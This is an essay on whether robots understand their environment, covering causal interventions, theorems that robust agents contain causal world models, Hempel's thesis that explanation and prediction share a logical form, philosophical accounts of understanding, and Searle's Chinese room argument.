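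The philosopher James Woodward ties causal claims to what would happen under manipulation. In *Causation with a Human Face*, an interview on the Brain Inspired podcast, he explained that if C causes E, then changing C in the right way will change E, and that causal knowledge is useful because it helps us control what happens. In epistemology, Stephen Grimm argues that understanding is a kind of knowledge of causes, and that it includes being able to anticipate how changing one thing would change another. The computer scientist Judea Pearl developed much of the mathematics behind these ideas.

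### Seeing, doing and imagining

An *intervention* sets a variable from outside, whatever its usual causes would have made it. Pearl writes $do(X=x)$ for setting $X$ to $x$. To calculate the result, we need a causal Bayesian network, a diagram with arrows running from causes to effects, plus the probability of each variable's values given its direct causes, or parents. Each set of conditional probabilities describes a *mechanism*, which keeps working in the same way when other things change. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, give the rule as

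$$P(v \mid do(x)) = \prod_{i:\, v_i \notin x} P(v_i \mid pa_i)$$

for every outcome $v$ in which $X$ equals $x$, and zero for all other outcomes. Here $pa_i$ stands for the values of variable $i$'s parents. The product leaves out the mechanism that normally sets $X$ and keeps all the others.

Suppose a laboratory's supplier packs heavy goods in red boxes and light goods in blue ones, fifty of each. The goods determine a box's colour and weight, and the weight determines the robot's chance of lifting it, which is 0.3 for a heavy box and 0.9 for a light one. If the robot sees a red box, the box is heavy and the chance is 0.3. If somebody picks a box at random and paints it red, its colour no longer depends on the goods inside, so the chance is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.6.

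The difference can be larger than this. *A cubical formalisation of topos causal models* (2026) contains a machine-checked proof about a common cause that has the value 1 with probability $p$ and passes its value on to both $X$ and $Y$. Observing that $X$ is 1 makes it certain that $Y$ is 1, but setting $X$ to 1 leaves the probability that $Y$ is 1 at $p$, however small $p$ is.

Gebharter, Feldbacher-Escamilla and Sikorski (2026), in *A causal theory of suppositional reasoning*, describe a similar contrast in how people suppose things. If a person supposes that a box is red as if she had just learned it, she may also revise her beliefs about how it came to be red. If she instead asks what would follow if the box *were* red, she keeps its history fixed and revises only her beliefs about what the colour affects.

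Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels, which *Exogenous Isomorphism for Counterfactual Identifiability* (2025) lists as seeing, doing and imagining.

| Level | A question for the robot |
|---|---|
| Seeing | This box is red. How likely is the lift to succeed? |
| Doing | If somebody paints this box red, how likely is the lift to succeed? |
| Imagining | The robot gripped this box on the left and dropped it. Would a grip on the right have held? |

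Questions about imagining are *counterfactual*, because they concern what would have happened if something had been different. According to the causal hierarchy theorem, which Elias Bareinboim and colleagues published in 2022, observations alone almost never settle every question about interventions.

Even complete knowledge of what interventions do can leave counterfactual questions open. Nayebi (2026) proves this in *What Capable Agents Must Know* with two small models, recast here as two warehouses. In the first, half the boxes are flimsy and fail with either a left or a right grip, and the rest hold with either. In the second, every box is lopsided, half to the left and half to the right, so exactly one of the two grips holds. Each grip succeeds half the time in both warehouses. But if a left grip fails, a right grip on the same box would certainly have failed in the first warehouse and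 certainly have held in the second.

The robot could find out which warehouse it is in by picking up the dropped box with the other grip, provided the fall didn't shift the load. But if the cause of the failure lasted only a moment, a second try would not help, and the answer would have to come from an assumption. *Intervention and Conditioning in Causal Bayesian Networks* (2024) shows that a suitable independence assumption gives a single probability. If a box's response to one grip is independent of its response to the other, the probability here is 0.5. Without that assumption, it could be anywhere from 0 to 1.

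### Repainting the boxes

In the laboratory, a forecaster that reads colour and one that reads weight make identical forecasts, with a Brier score of 0.15. Now suppose somebody swaps the paint, so that heavy boxes are blue and light ones red. The weight reader still scores 0.15. The colour reader now outputs 0.3 for the light boxes, where 45 of 50 lifts succeed, and 0.9 for the heavy ones, where 15 of 50 succeed. Its squared errors are

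$$\text{light: } 45 \times 0.7^2 + 5 \times 0.3^2 = 22.05 + 0.45 = 22.5$$

$$\text{heavy: } 15 \times 0.1^2 + 35 \times 0.9^2 = 0.15 + 28.35 = 28.5$$

The squared errors total 51, or 0.51 per box. A forecaster that output 0.5 for every box would score 0.25. The colour reader's resolution is still 0.09, because colour still separates heavy boxes from light ones, but its reliability penalty has risen from 0 to 0.36. If the robot attempts a lift whenever the forecast exceeds one half, it now attempts only the heavy boxes, drops 35 of them, and calls a person for the light boxes, which it could nearly always have lifted.

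Somebody could also repaint the boxes at random, so that half of those at each weight end up red. *From Probability to Counterfactuals* (2024) compares Pearl's do-operator to a randomised controlled trial, and this repainting would be one. Colour would then carry no information about weight, and the colour reader would score 0.33.

| Paint | Weight reader | Colour reader | Colour reader after recalibration |
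|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Swapped | 0.15 | 0.51 | 0.15 |
| Random | 0.15 | 0.33 | 0.24 |

After the swap, recalibration repairs the colour reader completely, but only once there are enough outcomes from the repainted boxes, whereas the weight reader is right from the first box. *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, gives a similar example from driving. An agent trained mostly in clear weather might learn that a blue sky means it is safe to accelerate, then fail in overcast Seattle, even though the relevant road geometry and traffic rules still work the same way.

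### What a robot learns from its own actions

A robot that acts has an advantage over one that only watches, because each of its actions is an intervention. If the robot chooses an action using only its recorded sensor readings, hidden variables can affect the choice only through those readings. So among cases with the same readings, the success rate after an action equals the success rate under $do(\text{action})$.

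The two rates can differ if the robot learns from someone else's actions. Suppose human operators lifted a box slowly whenever it felt fragile, and the log doesn't record which boxes felt fragile. Slow lifts may then fail more often in the log than fast ones, even if lifting slowly helps with every box. *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* calls variables like fragility *hidden confounders*, because they influence several parts of a decision process without being observed.

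The robot's own experience can also reveal which features of the present affect which features of the next moment. According to *Towards Causal Model-Based Policy Optimization* (2025), an agent can recover this structure by testing for conditional independence, as long as there are no unobserved confounders. The paper then uses the structure to generate simulated experience for training a policy, so that it still performs well when irrelevant variables shift.

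But a robot can predict the results of all its own actions without knowing how other variables affect one another within a single time step. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, point out that a model of how each state leads to the next usually fits either direction of causation between two such variables. Suppose a conveyor motor is hot and shaking in 40 percent of readings, cool and still in 40 percent, hot and still in 10 percent, and cool and shaking in 10 percent. If heat causes the shaking, a fan that keeps the motor cool lowers the chance of shaking from 50 percent to 20 percent. If shaking causes the heat, the fan leaves the chance at 50 percent. A robot that never touches the motor can plan its lifts equally well without knowing which causes which, and needs to know only if a technician installs the fan.

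### Why robustness requires a causal model

In 1970, Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published a theorem titled "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". Richens and Everitt note that the theorem proves much less than its title suggests, because a trivial regulator can satisfy it. They set out to prove a stronger result about agents that cope with *distribution shift*, a difference between the situations an agent was trained on and those it meets in use.

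They treat each shift as an intervention, tell the agent which one has happened, and give it no chance to retrain. They measure performance by *regret*, the gap between the agent's expected score and the best achievable one. The shifts include every *local* intervention, which changes a variable by a rule that ignores the other variables, and every mixture of local interventions, where one of several happens with given probabilities. The theorems also assume that the agent's decision doesn't affect the parts of the environment that determine its score, and that the best decision depends on how the environment behaves. Forecasting whether a box will hold meets the first of these assumptions, but moving the box generally does not.

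Under these assumptions, for almost all tasks, if an agent is optimal under every such shift, its policies determine the whole causal network of variables that influence the score, including ones the agent never observes. The exceptions are finely tuned cases, such as when a variable changes the spread of the score but never its average. If the agent's regret is at most a small amount $\delta$, an observer can still recover an approximate network, but its errors grow in proportion to $\delta$ and it may miss weak causal links. Richens and Everitt also prove a converse, that an accurate causal network is enough to find good policies under these shifts.

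The proof treats the agent's choices as measurements. Suppose the robot scores a point for correctly labelling a box "will hold" or "will slip". It knows that, with probability $q$, somebody will fit a clamp that guarantees a hold, and that otherwise somebody will fill the box with heavy goods. If heavy boxes hold with probability $p$, the overall chance of a hold is

$$q + (1-q)\,p$$

An optimal robot changes its label when this passes one half. An observer who sees the change at $q = 2/7$ can solve for $p = 0.3$ without watching any lifts. If the robot's regret can be as high as 0.04 points, the change can come between about $q = 0.26$ and $q = 0.31$, which puts $p$ between 0.27 and 0.33. Repeating the test with different paint would show that colour makes no difference, and the observer could recover the remaining mechanisms by using other mixtures.

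Richens and Everitt conclude from this result that "there is no robust control without 'understanding'", where understanding means having learned a causal model. This says less about actual robots than it seems to, because the theorem applies in full only to a robot that does well under interventions on every variable in its environment. Richens and Everitt expect that a robot robust to fewer shifts would reveal only part of the causal network.

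### Long goals and short ones

Some robotics researchers doubted that robots need world models at all. One of them, Rodney Brooks, proposed that the world is its own best model, and that intelligent behaviour can come from perceiving and acting without internal representations. Richens and colleagues argue against this from a different kind of competence, the ability to achieve many goals in one unchanging environment.

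They assume that the agent sees the full state of the environment, that there are finitely many states, each reachable from every other, and that the transition probabilities never change. The agent has at least two actions to choose from, and its policy involves no randomness. A goal can be a sequence of up to $n$ subgoals or a choice between such sequences. For every goal, the agent's chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best achievable chance. An algorithm that sees only the agent's policy can then estimate the probability $P$ of any transition with an error of at most

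$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

If pushing a closed door opens it 80 percent of the time and $\delta$ is 0.1, the bound is about 0.19 for goals with 11 subgoals and 0.06 for goals with 101.

The algorithm offers the agent a choice between two incompatible goals. Suppose the door closes after each opening. The robot can aim for at most $k$ successes in a hundred pushes or for more than $k$, and its first action commits it to one of these goals. If each push works 80 percent of the time, the best choice is "more than $k$" up to $k = 79$ and "at most $k$" from 80 onward. The value of $k$ at which a competent robot switches therefore reveals the success rate, even if nobody designed any part of its software as a world model.

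Agents whose goals concern only the next moment need no such model. Richens and colleagues prove that even an optimal policy for such goals places no useful limits on the transition probabilities. For example, if a robot's goal is to open a door immediately and waiting never opens it, the robot should push whether pushing works 30 percent of the time or 90 percent.

They also ran an experiment in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents they trained failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions. A simplified algorithm still recovered the transition probabilities with low average error, and the error shrank as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

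Richens and colleagues caution that the theorem shows only that a policy encodes a world model, not that the agent plans with it or knows anything in a deeper sense. If a robotic version of Block's lookup table stored the best action for every history and goal, it would satisfy the theorem's conditions, and an observer could extract a world model from it. Anyone who denies that the table understands its surroundings therefore can't treat a recoverable world model as proof of understanding.

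### What the 2026 results add

Later papers relax some of these assumptions. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) credits Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) with extending the causal theorem to sequences of decisions that affect the environment. It also notes that the earlier theorems assume the agent receives a label for its current task or shift. A robot in a repainted warehouse gets no label, so any information about the change has to be in its memory. Richens and Everitt had partly anticipated this, arguing that an agent needs all the knowledge for unannounced shifts that it would need for announced ones.

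A robot can infer an unannounced shift by Bayesian updating. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) proposes a planner whose belief covers the state of the surroundings and the interventions that may have changed them. Suppose a robot that reads only colour gives a paint swap a probability of 0.05. A successful lift of a red box is three times as likely after a swap as before, so three successes in a row raise the probability of a swap to about 0.59, and a fourth raises it to 0.81. As with the kidnapped robot, this works only if the software represents the possibility of a swap.

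Nayebi requires only low regret on average, allows policies that choose at random, and covers agents that see only part of their surroundings. For example, a robot that usually bets correctly on whether a drawer will open has to remember any earlier evidence about the hidden latch. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, also extends the 2025 theorem to partial observation, though Nayebi notes that the goals in that paper are still fully observed.

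How precisely an observer can recover a robot's probabilities depends on the bets it is offered. A robot that gives the drawer a 0.6 chance of opening and one that gives it 0.9 will both bet that it opens. To tell them apart, Nayebi has the agent choose between betting on the event and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning, then repeats the choice with different lotteries. With ten lotteries whose chances of winning are evenly spaced and an average regret of 0.01, the recovered probabilities have a typical error of at most about 0.15. Nayebi adds that no theorem can guarantee that an agent distinguishes internal states its goals never test.

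### Whether causal knowledge is only more prediction

A critic can accept all of this and still argue that causal knowledge is only prediction. The colour reader fails after the swap because its probabilities are then wrong. If a forecaster were calibrated and had good resolution under every possible paint scheme and every other intervention, it could answer any question about what an intervention would change. Causal knowledge would then be calibrated prediction over a wider range of conditions.

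Pearl wrote that facts such as "mud does not cause rain" cannot be expressed in the vocabulary of probability. Lattimore and Rohde (2019) quote this passage in *Replacing the do-calculus with Bayes rule* and reply that ordinary Bayesian statistics can estimate the effects of interventions, provided the model explicitly represents what an intervention would change.

One way to do this for the boxes is to add a variable for the painter, who may be idle, painting boxes red or painting them blue. The chance of lifting a red box is 0.3 when the painter is idle and 0.6 when the painter has made the box red. Both are ordinary conditional probabilities. Huber likewise argues in *Intervening is Conditioning* that we can regard probabilities after an intervention as conditional probabilities. *Probabilistic Modelling is Sufficient for Causal Inference* (2025) treats Pearl's notation as shorthand for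 a joint probability model of the observed and intervened-on situations.

In a talk, *A Bayesian Reduction of Causation in Causal Models*, Mohseni (2025) goes further and disputes Bareinboim and colleagues' claim to have proved that causal statements can't be reduced to probabilistic ones. He offers a general reduction of statements about interventions. Herrmann, Mohseni, Levinstein and Rushing develop the idea in a forthcoming paper, *A Bayesian Reduction of Causation*, which, according to Nayebi, works by adding variables. If so, the reduction is compatible with the hierarchy theorem itself, which concerns what observations of the original variables can determine. Adding the painter as a variable doesn't produce any data about painted boxes.

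The laboratory's records cover only days when the painter was idle. To get 0.6 from them, the modeller has to assume that painting a box doesn't change its weight, and that weight affects lifting the same way regardless of who chose the colour. These are the assumptions about stable mechanisms that Pearl's diagrams encode. The reduction shows that we can state them in terms of probability, but a robot still needs some way to obtain them.

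This would not trouble Norton (2022), who argues in *The Metaphysics of Causation* that causal metaphysics adds nothing factual to the relations science has discovered, and is at best a way of labelling them that may have practical uses. Papineau, by contrast, develops a theory of what causation is to explain why researchers can draw causal conclusions from probabilities. An engineer can leave that dispute open, since both sides can agree that the colour reader will drop boxes after a swap.

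Counterfactual questions are harder for the critic. The robot can compare its forecasts with what happens after a left grip and after a right grip, but nobody can observe both on the same attempt. The robot therefore has no frequency against which to check a probability that the other grip would have held, unless the cause of the failure persists and it can try again. When Mohseni describes his reduction in the talk, he covers interventions and doesn't mention counterfactuals.

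Nobody can test every combination of interventions in advance. Suppose a warehouse has 20 features with two values each, and somebody may leave each feature alone or set it to either value. There are then $3^{20}$, or about 3.5 billion, combinations. If every feature has at most three direct causes, a causal network needs no more than 160 probabilities to predict the results of every combination. A robot with the right network can make forecasts for conditions it has never met, whereas a record of past accuracy covers only the conditions somebody has tried.

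Defenders of the compact-prediction view can accept much of this reply. They only have to count the results of possible interventions among the data that a good model should compress, and 160 numbers are a very short description of 3.5 billion experiments. But the network's forecasts are right only if its mechanisms stay the same, and usually nobody can check that for every combination either. The weight reader's score of 0.15 on repainted boxes assumes that paint doesn't affect grip. If the new red paint is glossy and the gripper slips on it, the robot will drop many of the light boxes too, and the weight reader will still give each a 0.9 chance of success.

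## The view that understanding is being able to explain why

The weight reader drops light boxes in glossy red paint because its model records that weight affects lifting but contains nothing about why. A gripper with two fingers holds a box by friction. If each finger presses with force $N$, the heaviest weight the grip can support is

$$W_{\max} = 2\mu N$$

where the coefficient of friction $\mu$ measures how well the fingers hold on to the box's surface. With 40 newtons per finger and $\mu = 0.5$, the grip supports 40 newtons, or about 4 kilograms. If glossy paint lowers $\mu$ to 0.2, the limit falls to about 1.6 kilograms, and a 2-kilogram box slips. A robot that had this formula, and some way of telling that a surface is slippery, could expect the failure before it dropped anything.

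Many philosophers hold that understanding something means being able to explain why it happens. The friction formula explains the dropped boxes, but it also predicts better than a rule about weight, so explaining may not add anything to predicting from good laws. The philosopher Carl Hempel thought explanation and prediction were logically the same.

### Hempel's thesis and its counterexamples

Hempel and Oppenheim (1948), in *Studies in the Logic of Explanation*, treat an explanation as an argument. Its premises are general laws and particular facts, all true and testable, and its conclusion describes the event. The conclusion must follow logically from the premises, and the laws must be needed to derive it. In one of their examples, the mercury in a thermometer plunged into hot water drops briefly before it rises. The glass warms and expands first, which makes more room for the mercury.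 Once the heat reaches the mercury, it rises because it expands much more than glass does.

Anyone who had put these premises together beforehand could have predicted the drop and the rise. Hempel and Oppenheim conclude that explanation and prediction have the same logical form and differ only in whether we already know the event has happened. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Explanation*, Hempel later also allowed explanations from statistical laws, as long as they made the event highly probable. On that version, a heavy box's weight could help explain why the robot dropped it, but it could not explain a successful lift, which had only a 0.3 chance.

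Hempel also came to separate two claims in the thesis: that every adequate explanation could have served as a prediction, and that every adequate prediction could serve as an explanation. If the second claim were true, a robot that derived accurate forecasts from laws would already have all it needed to explain events. The well-known counterexamples, which Salmon collects in *The Second Decade (1958-67)*, mainly challenge this claim.

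When the sun stands at an angle $\theta$ above the horizon, a flagpole of height $h$ casts a shadow of length $s = h/\tan\theta$. At 30 degrees, a 10-metre pole has a shadow of about 17.3 metres. We can also compute the height from the shadow, but the shadow doesn't explain why the pole is 10 metres tall. A robot could similarly calculate a box's weight by loosening its grip until the box starts to slip. If this happens at 20 newtons per finger and the coefficient of friction $\mu$ is 0.5, the box weighs 20 newtons, but the slip doesn't explain why it weighs that much.

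A sharp fall in a barometer's reading predicts a storm without explaining it. Sailors likewise predicted the tides from the position and phase of the moon long before Newton, and Salmon remarks that they did not claim to have a scientific explanation. Of these cases, the sailors are most like a well-calibrated robot, because they forecast reliably without knowing why their forecasts worked.

Salmon argues that an explanation has to cite causes. The pole causes its shadow, and changes in the atmosphere cause both the barometer's fall and the storm. Hempel did not want to rest his account on an unanalysed notion of cause, and he had a reply to cases like the barometer. Small whitish spots inside the cheeks are an early sign of measles, so a doctor can use them to predict the fever that follows, but we would hesitate to say that they explain it. Hempel suggested that we may hesitate because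 we doubt that measles *always* follows the spots. A small local dose of the virus might produce the spots without the disease, and then the generalisation would not be a law. This reply comes close to conceding Salmon's point, because producing the spots artificially is an intervention. It also doesn't address the flagpole, because the law about light holds whether we calculate the shadow's length from the pole's height or the height from the shadow.

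Salmon had earlier tried to do without causes. On his statistical relevance model of 1971, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents it, a property $C$ is relevant to why members of a group $A$ have property $B$ only if

$$P(B \mid A, C) \neq P(B \mid A)$$

Men who take birth control pills never become pregnant, but the pills don't explain why, since the probability is the same for men who don't take them. On Salmon's early model, we explain an outcome by dividing the group by every relevant property, giving the probability in each subgroup and saying which subgroup the case belongs to. Forecaster B's separate probabilities for light and heavy boxes have almost exactly this form, so on this model good resolution comes close to being an explanation. But in the laboratory, colour and weight divide the boxes into the same groups, so we can't use Salmon's model to tell which of the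 two explains why boxes were dropped.

### Four accounts of understanding why

Philosophers who treat explanation as central to understanding usually think that explaining something requires more than citing its causes, though they disagree about what else is required. If citing causes were enough, the robot would need only the knowledge of interventions that Woodward and Pearl describe.

Michael Friedman argued in 1974 that a theory of explanation has to show how explanations give us understanding. *An Inferential Model of Scientific Understanding* starts from this challenge. Friedman's own answer was that explanations unify, and that we understand the world better as we reduce the number of facts we have to accept without explanation. Philip Kitcher developed this into an account on which we explain many things by reusing a few patterns of argument. On his account, deriving an object's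 height from its shadow doesn't explain the height, because it adds a pattern we don't need. We can already explain the height of a pole, or of a lamp in a dark cellar, by how somebody made it.

A robot that met this standard would use one friction formula to work out what happens to boxes, cups and drawer handles. The patchwork of heuristics that Freeborn expects to find in most networks would do badly by that standard. Unification is similar to compression, but Kitcher counts patterns of argument, and it isn't clear how to count those in a network that contains no explicit arguments.

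Strevens (2013), in *No Understanding without Explanation*, defends what he calls the simple view, that a person understands why something happens if and only if she grasps a correct explanation of it. Grasping an explanation takes more than knowing that it is true. Someone may know from a reliable source that Newton's laws entail Kepler's, but if she can't see how the entailment works, she doesn't understand why Kepler's laws hold. An explanation can be correct even if it contains a false simplification. The ideal gas model leaves out long-range forces between molecules, and Strevens interprets this omission as a true claim that such forces make no difference to the approximate law the model explains. A robot's simulator that treats cups as perfectly rigid could be correct in the same way if bending makes no difference to whether the cup falls.

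In 2013 Strevens declined to say what grasping is and called the question perhaps the deepest in philosophy. In *Grasp and Scientific Understanding* (2024), he answered that a person grasps a property to the extent that she can recognise instances of it. Engineers can test a robot for this ability. A robot with a language model might print a fluent paragraph about friction whenever it drops a cup. If it couldn't tell a slippery cup from a dry one by sight or touch, it would not grasp the explanation by this standard.

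Henk de Regt argues that understanding depends on skill. In his view, scientists understand a phenomenon when they can explain it with a theory that is intelligible to them. One sign of intelligibility is that they can see roughly what the theory implies without doing the full calculation. By that standard, a robot that understands grasping should be able to tell that a wet cup needs a firmer grip without simulating a thousand attempts. A theory may be intelligible to one user and not to another, so two robots programmed with the same physics may not have the same understanding.

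Alison Hills lists abilities that come with understanding why something is so, including following someone else's explanation, giving one in your own words, and working out what would follow in a similar case where the reason was different. She describes someone with these abilities as having control of the relation between the fact and its reason. A robot could show some of these abilities by forecasting. If it understands that a cup slipped because it was wet, it should expect a dry cup not to slip. But a robot could make all such forecasts without being able to put the reason into words.

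### Dominoes, proofs and atoms

These accounts were written about people, but Gupta and Pruthi (2026) make a related argument about machines in *Beyond World Models*. They define a world model as an internal representation that tracks objects, their states and the rules by which those states change, and argue that having one falls short of human understanding. They don't claim machines can't understand, and they allow that other accounts of understanding may suit world models better. Their argument relies on three cases from earlier writers.

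In a thought experiment by Douglas Hofstadter, somebody builds a computer out of dominoes that spring back up soon after they fall, so that chains of them can carry signals around loops. To find out whether 641 is prime, she lines up 641 dominoes in an input stretch and tips the first one. If the machine finds a divisor, a signal runs down a "divisor stretch", and if it finds none, a signal runs down a "prime stretch". Because 641 is prime, the dominoes in the divisor stretch never fall. We could use a model that tracks individual dominoes to explain that one of them didn't fall because its neighbour didn't, and that the neighbour didn't because its own neighbour didn't. Gupta and Pruthi say the explanation we want is that 641 is prime, and that no amount of tracking would supply it.

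The explanation also covers cases nobody has run. The same domino will stay up for 643 and 647, which are prime, and fall for 645, which is divisible by 5. Somebody who knows what the machine computes can predict this without simulating any dominoes, and would still be right if the builder rearranged the whole layout.

For mathematics, Gupta and Pruthi turn to Henri Poincaré, who observed that most people are not satisfied with checking that each step of a proof is correct. They also want to know why the steps come in that order. Otherwise the steps seem "engendered by caprice". Don Zagier's one-sentence proof that certain primes are the sum of two squares shows how far apart checking and understanding can be. For 641, the proof considers every triple of positive whole numbers with

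$$x^2 + 4yz = 641$$

A rather strange rule pairs off all of these triples except (1, 1, 160), so their number is odd. Swapping $y$ and $z$ pairs each triple with a different one unless $y = z$, so an odd total means that at least one triple has $y = z$. That triple is (25, 2, 2), which gives $641 = 25^2 + 4^2$. Each step is easy to verify, but a reader may have no idea why anyone would think of this set or that rule. Gupta and Pruthi argue that a model that only tracks valid steps is in the same position, unable to identify the key idea, explain why a step was a natural one to try, or describe the overall strategy.

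Their remaining case is Karl Popper's discussion of Niels Bohr's theory of the atom. Bohr proposed in 1913 that electrons keep to certain orbits and emit light when they jump inwards. In hydrogen, a jump from the third orbit to the second emits red light with a wavelength of about 656 nanometres. Popper held that people can't understand the theory unless they know what problem it was meant to solve, which was to explain why atoms emit light only at sharply separated wavelengths. Someone could picture the orbits perfectly, or simulate the jumps, and still not know why Bohr restricted electrons to certain orbits.

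### Whether a world model could include "prime"

A defender of world models could respond that their states needn't describe only physical objects such as dominoes. One state could be "this number is prime". Gupta and Pruthi reply that if a state can stand for any mathematical property, strategy or piece of history, a defender can add a state for whatever understanding a model fails to capture. Nothing could then count as evidence against the framework, and the explanation would come entirely from the states the defender added.

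That complaint is fair when somebody adds states by hand after a failure, but the states in a learned world model come from training. Suppose that engineers train such a model on videos of the domino machine with inputs up to 1,000, and then claim that it represents primality. They could test it on 1,007, which is 19 × 53, and on 1,009, which is prime. They could also alter the internal activity that supposedly encodes primality, as Li's team did with Othello positions, and see whether the predicted signal moves to the other stretch. The claim could fail either test, so it is falsifiable. Gupta and Pruthi's reply does damage the general thesis that to understand is to have *some* world model, with no limit on what its states may be.

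A better objection to the "prime" state is that the domino machine already has a state that stands for "prime", namely a signal in the prime stretch, but nobody would say that the machine understands why the other dominoes stay up. So to understand, a system has to use the property elsewhere as well as represent it. For example, a robot that grasped what it is for 641 to be prime would know that 641 cups can't fill a rectangular tray with more than one row and more than one column. This is still a kind of prediction, but it is about trays, so no record of the dominoes would test it.

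### From proofs to cups

Gupta and Pruthi say they chose their cases because the gap is widest there, so those cases don't show that the same kind of gap exists when a robot picks up a cup. If the cup slips because it is wet, a world model that includes wetness and friction already contains the explanation, without any need for number theory or the history of physics.

The domino case applies best to robots. If a robot keeps trying to push a cup 9 centimetres wide into a slot 8 centimetres wide, a detailed simulator would correctly predict that each attempt fails, and could trace the contact forces that stopped the cup. The explanation is that the cup is wider than the slot, which also rules out every approach the robot hasn't tried. A planner without that fact might keep generating new angles, even though the simulator's probabilities were accurate every time. The right level of description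 is therefore useful, and scoring accuracy on the attempts made would not show that it was missing.

Poincaré's point also applies to plans. If a robot empties a cup before turning it over, we can ask why it acts in that order. The reason depends on the goal and on how that order compares with others, and the planner makes that comparison, not the world model. This supports Gupta and Pruthi's claim about world models alone, but a robot also has a planner. If the planner has compared the two orders and found that turning the cup over first spills the coffee, the system as a whole contains an answer to Poincaré's question.

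Popper's point hardly applies here, because it concerns understanding a theory, which Strevens separates from understanding a phenomenon. In his terms, to understand *with* a theory is to be able to use it to explain things, and people can do that even with theories they know to be false, such as the theory that burning releases phlogiston. A robot needs to handle cups, which it can do without knowing what problem led anyone to a theory of friction.

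### Understanding without explanation

Some philosophers deny that understanding requires an explanation. Peter Lipton's example is an orrery, a mechanical model of the solar system. Seen from Earth, the planets sometimes appear to move backwards across the sky. After playing with an orrery, a person may see why this happens but be unable to put it into words, so she has to show you the device. Lipton held that an explanation is something one can communicate, at least to oneself, so on his view she understands without having an explanation.

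Strevens replies that the person with the orrery does grasp an explanation but can't express it, though somebody else might be able to. This is reasonable, but it makes his standard for understanding much easier for a silent machine to meet. A robot that has learned to handle cups by running rollouts is a little like that person, and neither Lipton nor Strevens could conclude that it fails to understand just because it can't explain itself. By contrast, *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* treats the range of someone's predictions as only a rough measure of their understanding, and holds that science also demands the ability to communicate it. That demand makes sense for scientists, who have to teach and criticise one another, but less clearly for a dishwashing robot, unless people need its explanations to decide whether to trust it.

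Philosophers also dispute whether understanding requires belief. Hannon, in *Recent Work in the Epistemology of Understanding*, lists whether understanding needs truth, belief or justification among the questions that have shaped the field. Finnur Dellsén argues that it needs neither justification nor belief. "Belief" here means taking something to be true, not a robot's probability distribution. People can use a model to think about and understand things without being convinced that the model is true. This view suits robots well, since it would be odd to ask whether a planner that models cups as rigid is convinced that they are.

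Dellsén proposes that understanding a phenomenon means grasping an accurate and comprehensive model of what depends on what around it. Such a model can improve without yielding any new explanation. For example, a robot that learns that colour makes no difference to lifting has improved its model, but it has not learned why any particular box fell. On this view, understanding is again close to knowledge of interventions, and explanation is one of its uses.

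If Dellsén is right that understanding doesn't require justification, though, a robot could understand why cups slip by having the correct model, even if neither the robot nor its makers had good evidence that the model was correct. They might even have misleading evidence against it. The claim that the robot understands cups could then be true without giving anyone a reason to let it handle them unsupervised.

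## The view that only a subject with meanings of its own can understand

A person could do the door robot's arithmetic without knowing that it concerned a door. Her instructions use one squiggle for "open" and another for "closed", and list which numbers to multiply and divide. She writes 0.75 beside one squiggle and 0.25 beside the other. Her probabilities are as well calibrated as the robot's because they are the same numbers, but nobody would say that she understood anything about a door.

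The philosopher John Searle built an argument on a case like this. He and others with related views deny that a program can understand just by containing the right model, even if the model is compact, correctly predicts the effects of interventions and includes the friction formula. They hold that a system's states must also mean something to the system itself, not only to the people who read its output.

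### The Chinese room

Searle was responding to programs that Roger Schank's group at Yale wrote in the 1970s to answer questions about stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burned to a crisp and storms out without paying. Such a program could answer that the man did not eat the hamburger, although the story doesn't say so. Some researchers claimed that the machine literally understood the story.

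In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) imagines himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing, which he can't read, and a book of rules in English. He uses the rules to choose which Chinese symbols to send out in response to those that come in, identifying every symbol by its shape alone. Unknown to him, the incoming symbols are stories and questions, and the ones he sends out are answers as good as a native speaker's. He also answers questions in English about English stories. From outside, his answers in both languages look equally good, but he understands only the English ones.

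Searle uses the name "strong AI" for the thesis that running the right program is enough for understanding. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* gives his case against it in a form close to this:

1. If strong AI is right, some program for Chinese gives an understanding of Chinese to anything that runs it.
2. Searle could run this program and still not understand Chinese.
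3. So strong AI is wrong.

In 1984 he gave a more general version of the argument. Programs are purely formal, meaning they operate on symbols by shape. Human minds have contents, because thoughts are about things. Manipulating shapes is not enough to produce contents, a premise he supports with the room. A program is therefore not enough to produce a mind.

Searle's objection differs from the one about Block's lookup table because it applies equally to a short, elegant program. He accepted that machines can think, since he regarded the brain as a machine that does. He held that understanding depends on the brain's physical and chemical powers, and he considered it an empirical question whether some other chemistry could have them.

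The most common response, the *systems reply*, is that the man is only one part of a system, and the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules and the symbols, leave the room and do everything in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't know which Chinese word refers to hamburgers. Searle adds that if inputs, outputs and a program in between were enough for understanding, we would have to say that stomachs understand things too.

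The philosopher David Cole replies that if someone asks in Chinese, "How tall are you?" or "What did you have for breakfast?", the answers won't describe Searle's height or breakfast. If anyone understands the questions, it is somebody with different memories and opinions, so Searle's ignorance doesn't show that nobody understands them. This seems right to me as a criticism of inferring that the system doesn't understand because the man doesn't. But it gives no positive reason to think that the system understands, so it need not persuade someone who already found that idea absurd.

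### Cameras, limbs and the meanings of symbols

For robots, the more important response is the *robot reply*. Its defenders concede that a computer in a closed room doesn't know what a hamburger is, but propose giving it a camera, arms and wheels. The computer's symbol for hamburgers would then be causally connected to actual hamburgers, which the robot could see and pick up.

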